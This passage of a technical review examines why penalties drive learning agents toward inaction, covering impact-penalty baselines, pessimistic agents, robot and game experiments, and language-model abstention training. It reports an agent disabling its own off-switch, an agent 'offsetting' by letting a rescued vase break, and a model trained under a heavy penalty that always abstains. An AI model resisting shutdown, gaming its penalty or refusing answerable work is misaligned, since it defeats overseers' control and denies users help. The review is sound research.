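If the baseline is the world's starting state, which is the most natural choice, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues test this baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent only has to reach a goal square. When the penalty measured relative reachability or attainable utility against the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the customer from eating it, because an eaten dish cannot be restored.

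A baseline of inaction avoids this. It compares the actual world with the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything, and in that world the customer eats the sushi too. This baseline causes trouble in another test, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off.

Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so after the rescue the intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent is penalized at every step. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. With several versions of the penalty, the trained agent collected its 50 points and then did this, and the vase broke. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

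The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive by comparing the actual outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives one penalty, at the step when it moves the vase. On the next step, doing nothing leaves the vase safely on the floor, so there is no further penalty to avoid. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline passed both the sushi test and the vase test.

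Comparing only the present moment misses delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks some steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. Both groups therefore simulate what happens if the agent does nothing more, both with and without the action, and compare the results. Turner and colleagues' simplest version lacked this simulation, and at ordinary penalty weights the agent disabled its own off-switch.

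### How much weight is too much

Under both the stepwise baseline and the plain inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing matches its baseline at every step and is never penalized. (Only the starting-state baseline can penalize inaction.) So if an active policy earns $G$ more task reward than doing nothing, and its deviations add up to $D$, doing nothing scores better when β exceeds $G/D$.

How soon that happens depends on the task. A robot that can walk around the vase keeps $D$ small, so even a large β does not stop it. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. If the omelette is worth 50 and the broken eggs count as a deviation of 0.5, the penalty exceeds the reward once β is above 100, and the agent does better by not making the omelette. An impact penalty is therefore most likely to produce inaction when the task itself is to change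 something.

In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer pursue any of the other goals. The penalty for that step is therefore 1 before weighting, and the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − β, where β is the penalty weight. If β is above 1, the agent never goes to the goal. At their default weight of 0.67, the net reward is still 0.33. In the test where an agent can push a crate irretrievably into a corner, the side effects returned at small weights, so the useful range of weights also has a lower limit.

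Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300, mostly in tasks worth 50 points. At a weight of 0.1, the largest possible deviation subtracts only a tenth of a point per step, while at 300 a deviation of 0.17 cancels the whole reward. For each penalty and each test, they reported the weight that worked best, judged by a measure of good behaviour hidden from the agent. This is a fair way to find out what a penalty can do, but a designer in the real world would not have such a measure, or would not need the impact penalty if they did.

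Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a penalty weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This works only if some weight makes the agent both useful and careful. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* looked for such a weight in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles in which the agent works among easily damaged patterns of living cells.

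In one task, the agent has to remove certain patterns. Changing the penalty weight made little difference to its performance or to the damage it did until the weight reached about 0.35. Above that, performance fell quickly, and damage rose for a while before dropping to near zero. No intermediate weight made the agent do the job carefully, so a designer who lowered the weight step by step would have gone from an agent that did nothing to one that did the job carelessly.

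In a harder task the agent has to create new patterns. Weights & Biases scored the results with a formula that gives up to 75 points for the task and up to 25 for speed, then subtracts 200 times the side effects. An agent that never acts scores zero, and every trained agent in the sweep scored below zero, so by this formula doing nothing was better than using any of them. Doing nothing is not necessarily the best policy for the task, since an agent that created a few patterns and damaged nothing would score above zero.

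The discount factor may also have given the agent a reason to do nothing. While exploring, the agent tended to wreck its new patterns by accident and lose the reward it had earned for making them. Suppose it earns 1 point and loses it 20 steps later. With γ = 0.97, the value Weights & Biases chose for this task, the discounted total is 0.46 points. With γ = 0.999, the total is only 0.02, so the agent has almost no reason to build anything.

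In a third task, the agent only had to find the exit. Heavier penalty weights reduced the damage, but the agent did not reliably learn at any weight to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones, even though the penalty gave it an incentive to do so.

### Planning for the worst

A learner can also end up inactive under a moderate penalty if it gives too much weight to bad outcomes. Suppose the robot from the first example maximizes its worst possible total instead of its average. If it tries, its worst outcome is a crash, for a total of −2 − $P$. If standing still scores 0, it should never try, even at $P$ = 0. If standing still scores −10, it should try only when $P$ is below 8, compared with 350 for a robot that maximizes the average. The 5% chance of a crash doesn't affect these results, which would be the same if the chance were one in a billion.

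*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites an experimental finding that pessimism this extreme does more harm than good. The paper proposes a milder agent, which holds many possible models of the world, each with a probability. An agent that is 95% pessimistic takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than 95%. It then works out the average reward of each plan under each of those models and picks the plan whose lowest average is highest.

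Suppose one model has a probability of 0.9 and predicts a reward of 1 for some new action, while another has a probability of 0.1 and predicts 0. Doing nothing earns 0.2 under both. An 85% pessimistic agent considers only the first model and takes the action. A 95% pessimistic agent must also consider the second model, under which the action earns 0, so the agent does nothing. An agent that averaged over both models would value the action at 0.9 and take it.

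Cohen and Hutter use this to prove a safety result. For any event that has never happened, one of the models agrees with everything observed so far but predicts that all rewards will be zero forever after the event. No observation can contradict this model until the event occurs, so an agent that is pessimistic enough will keep it under consideration and, with high probability, never cause the event. The designer doesn't need to be able to describe the event, or even recognise it. But the argument doesn't depend on the event being bad, so the agent will be just as unwilling to cause a beneficial event that has never happened before.

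To keep such an agent from freezing, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human. The mentor chooses the action if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, and also steps in at random when, according to the agent's models, the mentor might do much better. They prove that in the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help die out. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

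The proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers and that real rewards never fall to zero. It doesn't limit how long learning takes, and there is no practical algorithm for a complex world. Still, it shows why the agent needs a mentor. A pessimistic agent avoids untried actions, and pessimism alone can't show it that some of them are fine.

### The dark room

Critics have long raised a similar worry about the free-energy principle, a neuroscience theory associated with Karl Friston, which holds that living things act to minimize surprise. If that were true, the critics argue, an animal should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising ever happens in one, but animals do not do this.

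*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The reply depends on how the theory defines the surprise of an observation, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the creature's own model gives it. The same room can therefore be surprising to one creature and not to another.

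Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,024 to being in silent darkness and 1 in 8 to each of seven ordinary daytime scenes. With base-2 logarithms, each moment in a dark room has a surprise of 10, compared with 3 for a moment in a daytime scene. The room is therefore very surprising to this animal, even though it is monotonous. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that such expectations can be innate. For example, natural selection may have provided an expectation of not being hungry or thirsty. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a bat might be content in the dark room.

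This answers the objection logically, but it relies on expectations that experience does not erase. If the animal revised its model freely, a few weeks in the dark would teach it to expect darkness, and it would no longer have a reason to leave. The expectation of food and daylight therefore plays the same role as a reward in other systems. A machine that minimizes surprise using a model learned entirely from its own observations would have no such expectation unless someone supplied it, so the dark room remains a good solution for that machine.

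### Inaction as a safe default

Many of these designs treat inaction as the safe fallback, and there is a reasonable case for that. If an agent does nothing, its designers can correct it and try again, but they can't undo damage such as a broken vase. Turner and colleagues built this preference into their tests, which give a score of 1 for reaching the goal without a side effect, 0 for doing nothing, and −1 for reaching the goal with a side effect. In one of the five tests, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best possible outcome is failing to reach the goal.

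The case is weaker when other people or things depend on the agent. If the penalty counts every change, as attainable utility preservation does, then it penalizes rescuing the vase from the belt, and with a large enough weight the best policy is to let the vase break. The agent receives no penalty for that, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The starting-state baseline would penalize the broken vase, but that baseline also led the agent to take away the customer's sushi. Neither baseline accounts for the fact that people want the vase whole and the sushi eaten.

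Krakovna and colleagues give a more serious example. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing therefore uses the crash as its baseline, and the agent is not penalized even for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a different baseline, such as following the road, but acknowledge that this is hard to define in a way that carries over to other tasks.

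Knox and colleagues faced the same problem when they needed a score for inaction in a motorway task. Stopping on the motorway would have been unsafe, so they assumed that the car had the option of not setting out. Not starting a trip and stopping partway through one are both inaction, but only stopping partway blocks traffic, as some driverless cars have done on real streets.

Suppose that in the first example, standing still does $H$ units of harm to whoever was relying on the robot. Inaction is then best only when 7.5 − 0.05$P$ is less than −$H$, that is, when $P$ exceeds 150 + 20$H$. With $H$ = 10 the limit is 350, the same as with a penalty of 0.1 per step for idling. A designer who leaves $H$ out has set it to zero, which lowers the crash penalty at which the robot stops trying by 20 for each unit of harm.

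## Experiments with agents in games, simulators and robots

A learner may stop acting before it discovers that the reward favours acting. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They proposed that ordinary learning could explain why people and organizations often seem averse to risk and change.

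### Giving up after a bad start

Suppose an action gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.6 and -2 with probability 0.4, for an average of 1. Doing nothing gives 0. A learner keeps a running average of the action's rewards and permanently drops the action if that average becomes negative.

40% of learners lose on their first try and never try again. Others give up later, for instance after one win and two losses. Even with no limit on the number of tries, about 55% of learners eventually abandon an action that would have benefited them.

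A learner that underestimates an action stops trying it, and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct the estimate. Overestimates correct themselves because the learner keeps trying the action. If an action loses 1 on average but happens to win at first, further losses soon bring the estimate down.

*Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers a stricter rule, using the example of a commuter who tries a new route to work and gives up as soon as the bad days equal or outnumber the good ones. If the full trial would have contained $k$ good days for each bad one, in random order, the chance of giving up too early is 2/(1+$k$), by the ballot theorem, a classical result on vote counting. That chance is 80% for a route that is good on six days out of ten, and still 20% for one that is good on nine out of ten.

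Continued exploration corrects the error. Suppose the learner in the first example still tries the abandoned action on one step in ten. After an initial loss, it needs on average about three more tries, or about 30 steps, to bring the running average back to zero or above. These tries do no harm here, because each gains 1 on average. But if the action really lost 1 on average, the same exploration would lose 0.1 per step for as long as it continued. Designers therefore often let a system explore a lot at first and less later, which makes a mistake late in training harder to correct.

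A learner can come to underestimate an action without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studies learners that try an action less often when it looks bad. In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. It then averages all the samples.

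If the first two samples average 1, ten more follow and dilute them, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts move the final average further from 0. As a result, the mean final average across learners is −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

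In general, if the learner starts with $k$ samples and then takes $h$ more after a good start or $l$ more after a bad one, the expected error in this example is

$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. Setting $l$ = 0 describes a learner that gives up completely after a bad start, and the error is then −0.235. With $l$ = 5 it is only −0.034. A few extra tries of an unpromising action thus remove most of the error, although more variable payoffs make it larger.

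Better statistics help only partly. Denrell proves that a learner that uses Bayes' rule to weigh all its evidence correctly has no bias on average. But when the payoffs and the learner's prior beliefs both follow normal distributions, and the learner samples more after a good start, most such learners still end up expecting a lower payoff than they did at the outset. A minority end up expecting a higher one, which balances the average.

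### A car that learns not to push

Mountain Car is a standard test problem from 1990. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so the car must first reverse up the hill on its left to gain speed.

Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* describes a version where the car can push with any force $a$ between −1 and 1. Each step subtracts $0.1a^2$ from the score, reaching the goal adds 100, and the episode lasts at most 999 steps.

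In MountainCarContinuous, a car that pushes with random forces, spread evenly over the permitted range, loses about 33 points in an episode if it misses the goal. Halving every force reduces the loss to about 8, and standing still reduces it to zero. Until the car first reaches the goal, it can raise its score only by pushing less, which also makes it less likely to get there. An older description of the task, the Gym wiki's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, warns that an agent that does not reach the target soon enough will find it "better not to move".

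The reward does not favour standing still, so a car that stops pushing is in a learning trap. Standing still scores zero, while reaching the goal earns 100 points. Pushing at full force for all 999 steps loses only 99.9 points, so any trip that reaches the goal scores above zero. Discounting narrows the margin. With γ = 0.99, a trip of 100 steps at full force is worth about 30, and a full-force trip beats standing still only if it takes fewer than about 240 steps. The passing score on the Gym wiki is 90, however, so a car that passes must lose less than 10 points to pushing.

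In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often a learner misses the goal. They used DDPG, then a common method for tasks where actions are continuous quantities such as forces. DDPG trains two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow each one. Training adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly, and random noise provides exploration.

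In 1,000 trials of each version, the car reached the goal within 50,000 steps 22% of the time when the noise altered the actions and 42% of the time when it altered the actor network's parameters.

Colas and colleagues compared this with a method that ignored the reward while exploring. It first tried random policies and recorded how far the car travelled and how much energy it used. It then repeatedly picked a random outcome to aim for and varied the earlier policy that had come closest to it. This method reached the goal after about 3,800 steps on average, usually while it was still trying random policies.

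A learner that ignored the reward could therefore find the goal easily. This supports the diagnosis of a learning trap, but Colas and colleagues counted first arrivals at the goal, so their figures do not show how many of the failing cars stood still.

Ignoring the reward hurt performance in a second task, in which a simulated two-legged figure has to run. The same exploration method averaged 2,140 there, compared with 5,445 for the better version of DDPG. The best results, averaging 6,118, came from exploring first and then training DDPG on the stored experience. In Mountain Car, however, this combination did only slightly better than DDPG alone, even though the stored experience came from a method that readily found the goal.

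### Successes that do not help

A learner can stay stuck in a poor policy even after it has found actions that earn a reward. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) showed this with a very simple task in *The Problem with DDPG*. The agent starts at one end of a line, and even the smallest step to the left earns the reward and ends the episode. The task has no penalty for effort or failure.

With its usual exploration noise, DDPG learned to step left in 94% of runs. Matheron and colleagues then made the agent choose a completely random action on 10% of steps so that it would find the reward regularly. About 1% of 10,000 runs still failed, and in every failed run the agent had settled on moving right as fast as it could.

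These agents had found the reward. After each failed episode of 50 steps, the algorithm trained on 5,000 samples of stored experience, about six of which were successes. After 20,000 steps, Matheron and colleagues replaced the agent's behaviour with the perfect policy, so that all the new experience was ideal, but the runs that had already got stuck did not recover.

This happens because the actor learns only from how the critic's estimates change around its current action. Before the agent finds any reward, random drift in the two networks can push the actor to one extreme, such as always moving right. The critic then learns, correctly, that stepping left across the starting line earns the reward and that any other action earns nothing as long as the actor keeps moving right. It therefore rates a slightly slower move to the right no higher than a fast one, so the actor receives no signal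 to change.

Early luck affected whether the agent learned the task. It always succeeded when it found the reward in the first 50 steps, which happened in 63% of runs, compared with 87% of the time when it had not found the reward within 1,600 steps.

This is clearly a learning trap, because there is no penalty that could make failure the better policy. The stuck agent keeps moving, so its policy is not strictly a do-nothing one, but a critic with flat value estimates could also keep an actor at zero force. In Mountain Car, the penalty for effort would make this worse by pushing the actor back toward zero.

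More exploration does not reliably get an agent out of this kind of trap. It failed in some runs here, although it is enough in the hot stove example. Matheron and colleagues changed the learning method so that the algorithm compared 100 possible actions and moved the actor towards the best one, instead of following the slope around its current choice. The success rate then quickly rose to 100%. An existing method called soft actor-critic, which chooses its actions partly at random, also solved the task immediately.

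The first of these changes also helped in two more complex robot simulations, although Matheron and colleagues caution that other faults may have contributed there. Flat regions still caused problems in Kumar and colleagues' 2026 auction experiments.

### Robots that stood still

Real robots need penalties for effort, because a policy trained without them may require movements that the motors can't make. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a policy for a four-legged robot called ANYmal entirely in simulation before running it on the real machine. Low penalties on the force and speed of the joints produced unnatural movements, while high penalties made the robot stand still.

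Hwangbo and colleagues call standing a local minimum, meaning that its penalty is lower than that of any similar behaviour but not necessarily lower than that of good walking. In a made-up example, a clumsy gait earns 1 point for following the commanded speed and loses 2 for effort, while a skilled gait earns 3 and loses 1.5. Standing scores 0, so the skilled gait is best, at 1.5. But a beginner can manage only the clumsy gait, which scores −1, so it learns to stand.

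Their remedy was to phase the penalties in. They multiplied every penalty by a factor that started at 0.3, but left the terms for the task itself at full strength. In the made-up example, the clumsy gait then scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so a beginner has a reason to move. After each round of training, the factor rose according to

$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}.$$

The penalty multiplier reaches about 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.61 after 300 and 0.94 after 1,000. By the end of training, the robot faces almost the full penalties, but it can already walk.

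The trained robot ran at 1.5 metres per second, beating the same machine's previous record of 1.2. In a test with random speed commands, a separately trained walking policy used an average joint torque of 8.23 newton-metres, compared with 11.7 for the best earlier controller.

This looks like a learning trap, because the final reward function was nearly the same as the one that had produced standing. If standing had been the best policy under the full penalties, the robot would have had a reason to return to it as the penalties rose. This isn't quite proof, since a robot that has learned to walk can also fail to switch to a better policy. Comparing the scores of the standing and walking policies under the full penalties could settle the question.

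Hwangbo and colleagues changed the reward during training but kept the final reward almost the same. Their evidence is still better than that from Chen and colleagues, who got a humanoid across stepping stones by adding a bonus to the reward. Knox and colleagues later recommended Hwangbo and colleagues' approach for crash penalties in self-driving cars.

Developers can look for this problem during training. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends tracking each part of the reward separately, because an agent may settle on whichever part is easiest to improve. If a robot were learning to stand still, its effort penalty would shrink towards zero while its reward for speed stayed low.

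### Fines for invalid actions

PyTorch's guide also warns that an agent may never repeat an action that led to failure early in training, even if the task requires it. One example is a simulated attack on a computer network. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, a simulator for studying network defense. The attacker earns points for taking over machines in a network of ten.

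The attacker has three types of action. Two exploit weaknesses to obtain credentials, and the third, "connect", uses those credentials to move to another machine. Each action also needs details such as the machine, port and credentials to use, and most combinations are invalid. When the attacker chose an invalid action, the program carried out a random valid one instead. Kunz and colleagues tried three ways of scoring invalid choices, using the same learning method and a network without a defender.

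| Treatment of an invalid action | Attacker's score |
|---|---|
| Fine of 1 point | 0 |
| No fine; the attacker keeps the reward of the substituted action | 283 |
| Reward set to 0 | 359 |

With the penalty, the attacker kept to actions it had learned were valid, even though they brought no reward. It never chose "connect", so it could not advance through the network. The second treatment worked much better but sometimes rewarded the attacker for an invalid choice, which made it harder to learn which choices were valid.

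Suppose that 1% of the possible "connect" commands are valid, and that a valid one earns 20 points. A random attempt then earns an average of 0.2 points without the 1-point penalty for invalid commands, and 0.2 − 0.99 = −0.79 points with it. The attacker has to make many random attempts to learn which details work, and the penalty discourages those attempts.

This is probably a learning trap. An attacker that issued only valid commands would avoid the penalty and could still earn hundreds of points, so attacking can score higher than doing nothing even with the penalty. It is less certain that the attacker could have learned to do this. One that earned 359 points but still made invalid choices on a fifth of its 2,000 steps would lose 400 points in penalties and score lower than one that did nothing.

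The difference between 0 and 283 is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between 283 and 359 may be partly due to chance. In a later test, an attacker of the same type, also trained without fines, averaged 321, with a margin of error of about 34.

The same study produced a second inactive attacker when Kunz and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together. The defender had to keep at least 60% of the network available. If it failed, it received a large penalty and the episode ended. Early in training it failed constantly, so the attacker kept having to start again and never got far into the network. By the time the defender had learned to avoid failing, it was good enough to keep the attacker out.

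The resulting attacker scored only 6 points in 2,000 steps, even with no defender present. An attacker choosing valid actions at random had earned about 61 points in episodes of only 140 steps. When Kunz and colleagues stopped ending episodes early, the jointly trained attacker scored 310 against an undefended network in one evaluation, although a later table lists only 118 for a jointly trained attacker. The attacker's own rewards had not changed, so the first result was a learning trap caused by another learner's mistakes.

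### Training only on the worst runs

Some designers care more about avoiding bad results than about the average result. A common form of risk-averse training therefore maximizes the average of the worst results, such as the worst 5%. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) showed that this can prevent a system from learning to succeed at all, a problem they call "blindness to success".

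If a system reaches its goal in 20 out of 100 episodes, training on the worst 5% keeps five failures and discards all 20 successes. The system may learn to make its failures less severe, for instance by not trying, but it learns nothing from its successes. Even at a success rate of 90%, the ten failures are enough to fill the five places. Successes enter the training data only once the success rate exceeds 95%.

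The remedy proposed by Greenberg and colleagues resembles the phased-in penalties for the legged robot. Training starts with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, so the system can learn to succeed before it concentrates on avoiding disasters. A second component generates more episodes with difficult conditions, so that the system still gets practice with them. They tested the combined method in a maze, a driving simulation and a resource-allocation task, and it succeeded in cases where standard risk-averse training failed completely.

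The final objective is the same with and without the remedy, so these failures are learning traps. But inaction after risk-averse training is not always a trap. Suppose the objective is the average reward over the worst 5% of episodes, and the reward is 10 for success, −10 for failure and 0 for doing nothing. If a system succeeds 90% of the time, its worst 5% of episodes are all failures, with an average of −10, so doing nothing is best. If it succeeds 99% of the time, only one in five of those episodes is a failure, so their average is 6 and the system should act. Whether the first system is right to do nothing therefore depends on whether training could have raised its success rate to 99%.

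### Waiting for a partner

When success requires two agents, each may stop trying because the other has stopped. Suppose two agents can each hunt or stay at home. Hunting together gives each a reward of 1, hunting alone brings a penalty of $k$, and staying at home gives 0. By the break-even formula, hunting is worthwhile only if the partner joins with probability above $k/(1+k)$.

With $k$ = 2, that probability is 2/3. If both agents start by hunting half the time, an attempt is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so both learn to hunt less. This makes each a worse partner for the other, and eventually neither hunts. If both start by hunting 80% of the time, an attempt is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and they end up always hunting together.

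Taken separately, each idle agent's inaction is correct abstention, because hunting without a partner loses 2. The pair is still in a learning trap, because each agent would earn 1 if both started hunting.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a harder version called the climbing game. Two players each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff. In the table, the first player chooses the row and the second the column.

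| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The players do best if both choose A. But if the second player chooses at random, A is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 to the first player, B is worth −5.7 and C is worth 1.7. The second player has even more reason to prefer C, which is worth 3.7 against a random partner. So both settle at first on C, the only choice that never loses, and earn 5.

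With some exploration, they can improve on this. The first player discovers that B yields a reward of 6 when the partner chooses C. Once the first player has switched to B, the second discovers that B yields 7. Claus and Boutilier observed this climb in their experiments, and the game is named after it.

The players stop improving once both play B and score 7, because either player who then tries A alone will usually lose 30. If the partner plays only A or B, A is the better choice only when the partner plays it more than 47% of the time. A partner that usually plays B but picks evenly among the three options on 10% of its moves plays A only 3.3% of the time. The players are in a learning trap, since both could score 11 by playing A together, although the trap leads to a mediocre result rather than to doing nothing.

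More exploration of the same kind would not solve this, because both players would choose A more often but mostly at different times, with a penalty of 30 each time. Claus and Boutilier suggested that players should favour actions whose best outcome is high. This would help here, since the best outcome of A is 11, but in a game with random payoffs it could lead players to favour an action because of one lucky result.

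### Lazy agents and lone hunters

An agent may also stop contributing because a teammate is better at the task. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the lazy agent problem. Once one agent learns something useful, the second is discouraged from exploring because its clumsy attempts interfere with the first and lower the team's reward.

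When agents share a team reward, a weaker agent can learn not to act. Suppose a football team receives a reward for each goal, and one player scores with half of its shots while the other scores with a tenth. Each time the weaker player takes a shot that the stronger one could have taken, the team scores 0.4 fewer goals on average. The weaker player learns to stop shooting, so it never gets the practice that might have made it just as good.

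When one player on a team shoots better than the other, letting that player shoot is the right choice for now. In tasks where two good players would score more than one, it becomes a learning trap. Sunehag and colleagues tested pairs of agents in small mazes where both had to act to get the best results. Their method estimates the value of a joint decision by adding up a separate value for each agent, so that each learns from its own contribution. With the same team reward, it performed better than training a single network to control both agents. This is evidence that leaving one agent idle in those mazes was a learning trap rather than the best division of labour.

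But adding up each agent's separate values causes a new problem when an action helps only if a partner joins in. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, tested this with eight agents hunting eight prey on a grid. The team earned 10 points when two agents standing next to the same prey tried to catch it at the same moment. If only one tried, the prey stayed free and the team lost points.

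With a fine of 1, an agent that joins its partner's attempt turns a team loss of 1 point into a gain of 10, an improvement of 11. An agent that tries alone loses the team 1 point. Trying is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the partner also tries is above 1/12 (8.3%). This threshold is lower than in the hunting example because the team also loses points when the partner tries alone. With a fine of 0.5, the threshold falls to 4.5%.

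Both figures seem low, but agents rarely coordinate early in training. Suppose a second agent is next to the same prey a third of the time and then chooses at random among six actions (moving in four directions, staying put and catching). It will join in only 5.6% of the time, which makes an attempt worthwhile at a fine of 0.5 but not at a fine of 1.

The method of Sunehag and colleagues worked when the fine was small but failed once it exceeded about 1. Böhmer and colleagues instead gave a value to each pair of actions, so catching together could have a high value even if catching alone had a low one. Their agents kept hunting at fines where the simpler method failed.

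The reward was not the problem here, because two agents that always strike together are never penalized, so the highest possible score is the same whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty only makes the agents lose more points while they learn to strike together.

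## Experiments with language models trained under penalties

The usual rewards for language models favour guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such scoring is one reason models confidently state falsehoods. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Xujun Che and three colleagues summarize the remedy Kalai's group proposed: penalize wrong answers, give partial or zero credit for abstaining, and tell the model the stakes.

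Stating a penalty in the prompt is not enough on its own to make a model abstain when it should. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested 11 leading models of 2025 on school mathematics, medical and science questions. Under the scoring rules in the prompt, "I don't know" earned 0 points and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and on the mathematics problems a heavier penalty hardly changed either figure. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10% of the questions wrong and the rest right averages −9.1 points per question, so it would score higher by never answering. The alternative is to build the penalty into training.

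### Results with light penalties

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty weight λ of 1, which puts the break-even probability at 0.5. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits the *TruthRL* reward with reducing false answers by 19.1%, but doesn't say whether that reduction is relative or in percentage points.

Both projects used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same question. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

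Pan and colleagues also use the group of responses to estimate how hard the question is. Suppose that four of eight responses abstain, one is right and three are wrong. The model was right in a quarter of its attempts, so the method adds 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the advantage of each abstention. If three of the four attempts had been right, it would have subtracted 0.5. This discourages abstention on questions the model can usually answer. But the method needs at least one attempt in the group, so it cannot help with a question on which the model always abstains.

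Pan and colleagues adjust the advantage because rewarding abstention directly weakens the signal to repeat a right answer. In the first case above, the average reward is −0.25, so the right answer is 1.25 above average. If each abstention earned 0.5, the average would rise to 0 and the right answer would be only 1 above it. When they tried changing the reward, abstention improved by 0.15 points on their main measure, but accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

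The experiment used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each trained for 20 steps on 656 factual questions. The models were then tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 question sets in which some questions have no good answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise. The main measure, F1, is high only if the model declines most of the unanswerable questions and few of the others.

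TIAR's advantage over the plain TruthRL reward is doubtful. With Llama, it had a higher F1 on 17 of the 31 sets. If each set were a coin flip, it would win at least that many 36% of the time. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% against 72.7%. The claim that TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories counts ties and uses whichever of the two models did better.

Pan and colleagues also ran each setting only once, and the results vary in ways that are hard to explain except by chance. On one set of questions about recent facts, Llama's accuracy was 54% without the adjustment, 37% at about a third of full strength, and 55% at full strength.

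The TruthRL results are better evidence that a light penalty need not produce a do-nothing policy. On a set of questions about known and unknown facts, Llama trained with the TruthRL reward declined every unanswerable question and still got 87% of the answerable ones right. On questions with false premises, it abstained too little, declining only 47% of those it should have.

### Raising the penalty

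*Honesty over Accuracy* reports experiments with higher penalties. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about who is lying. The runs differed only in the penalty weight λ, except that the training settings were also slightly different at λ = 0.

| Penalty weight λ | Break-even probability | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Almost never abstains; about 15% of answers wrong |
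| 1, 2 or 5 | 0.50 to 0.83 | Abstains on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones; under 2% wrong |
| 10 | 0.91 | Abstains more; under 1% wrong |
| 20 | 0.95 | Always abstains |

Up to λ = 10, the model behaves roughly as Chow's rule prescribes. The rule does not explain the silent model in the last row, even though few puzzles may offer the 95% chance of success it requires at λ = 20. The model trained at λ = 10 averaged at least 0.55 points per puzzle, with under 1% of answers wrong. At λ = 20, it would lose 10 more points for each wrong answer, which lowers its average by less than 0.1. It would therefore have earned at least 0.45 points per puzzle under the reward for which the silent model earned 0, leaving aside the penalties for badly formatted responses.

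The silent model was therefore in a learning trap. The two runs in *Honesty Is a Race* that ended in near-total abstention may have been caught in one too.

### How training closes the gate

Che and colleagues offer an explanation. They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate that the model passes through before it writes anything else. A number $v$ determines the probability of answering:

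$$\sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}.$$

The model answers 99.3% of the time at $v$ = 5, half the time at $v$ = 0 and 0.7% of the time at $v$ = −5.

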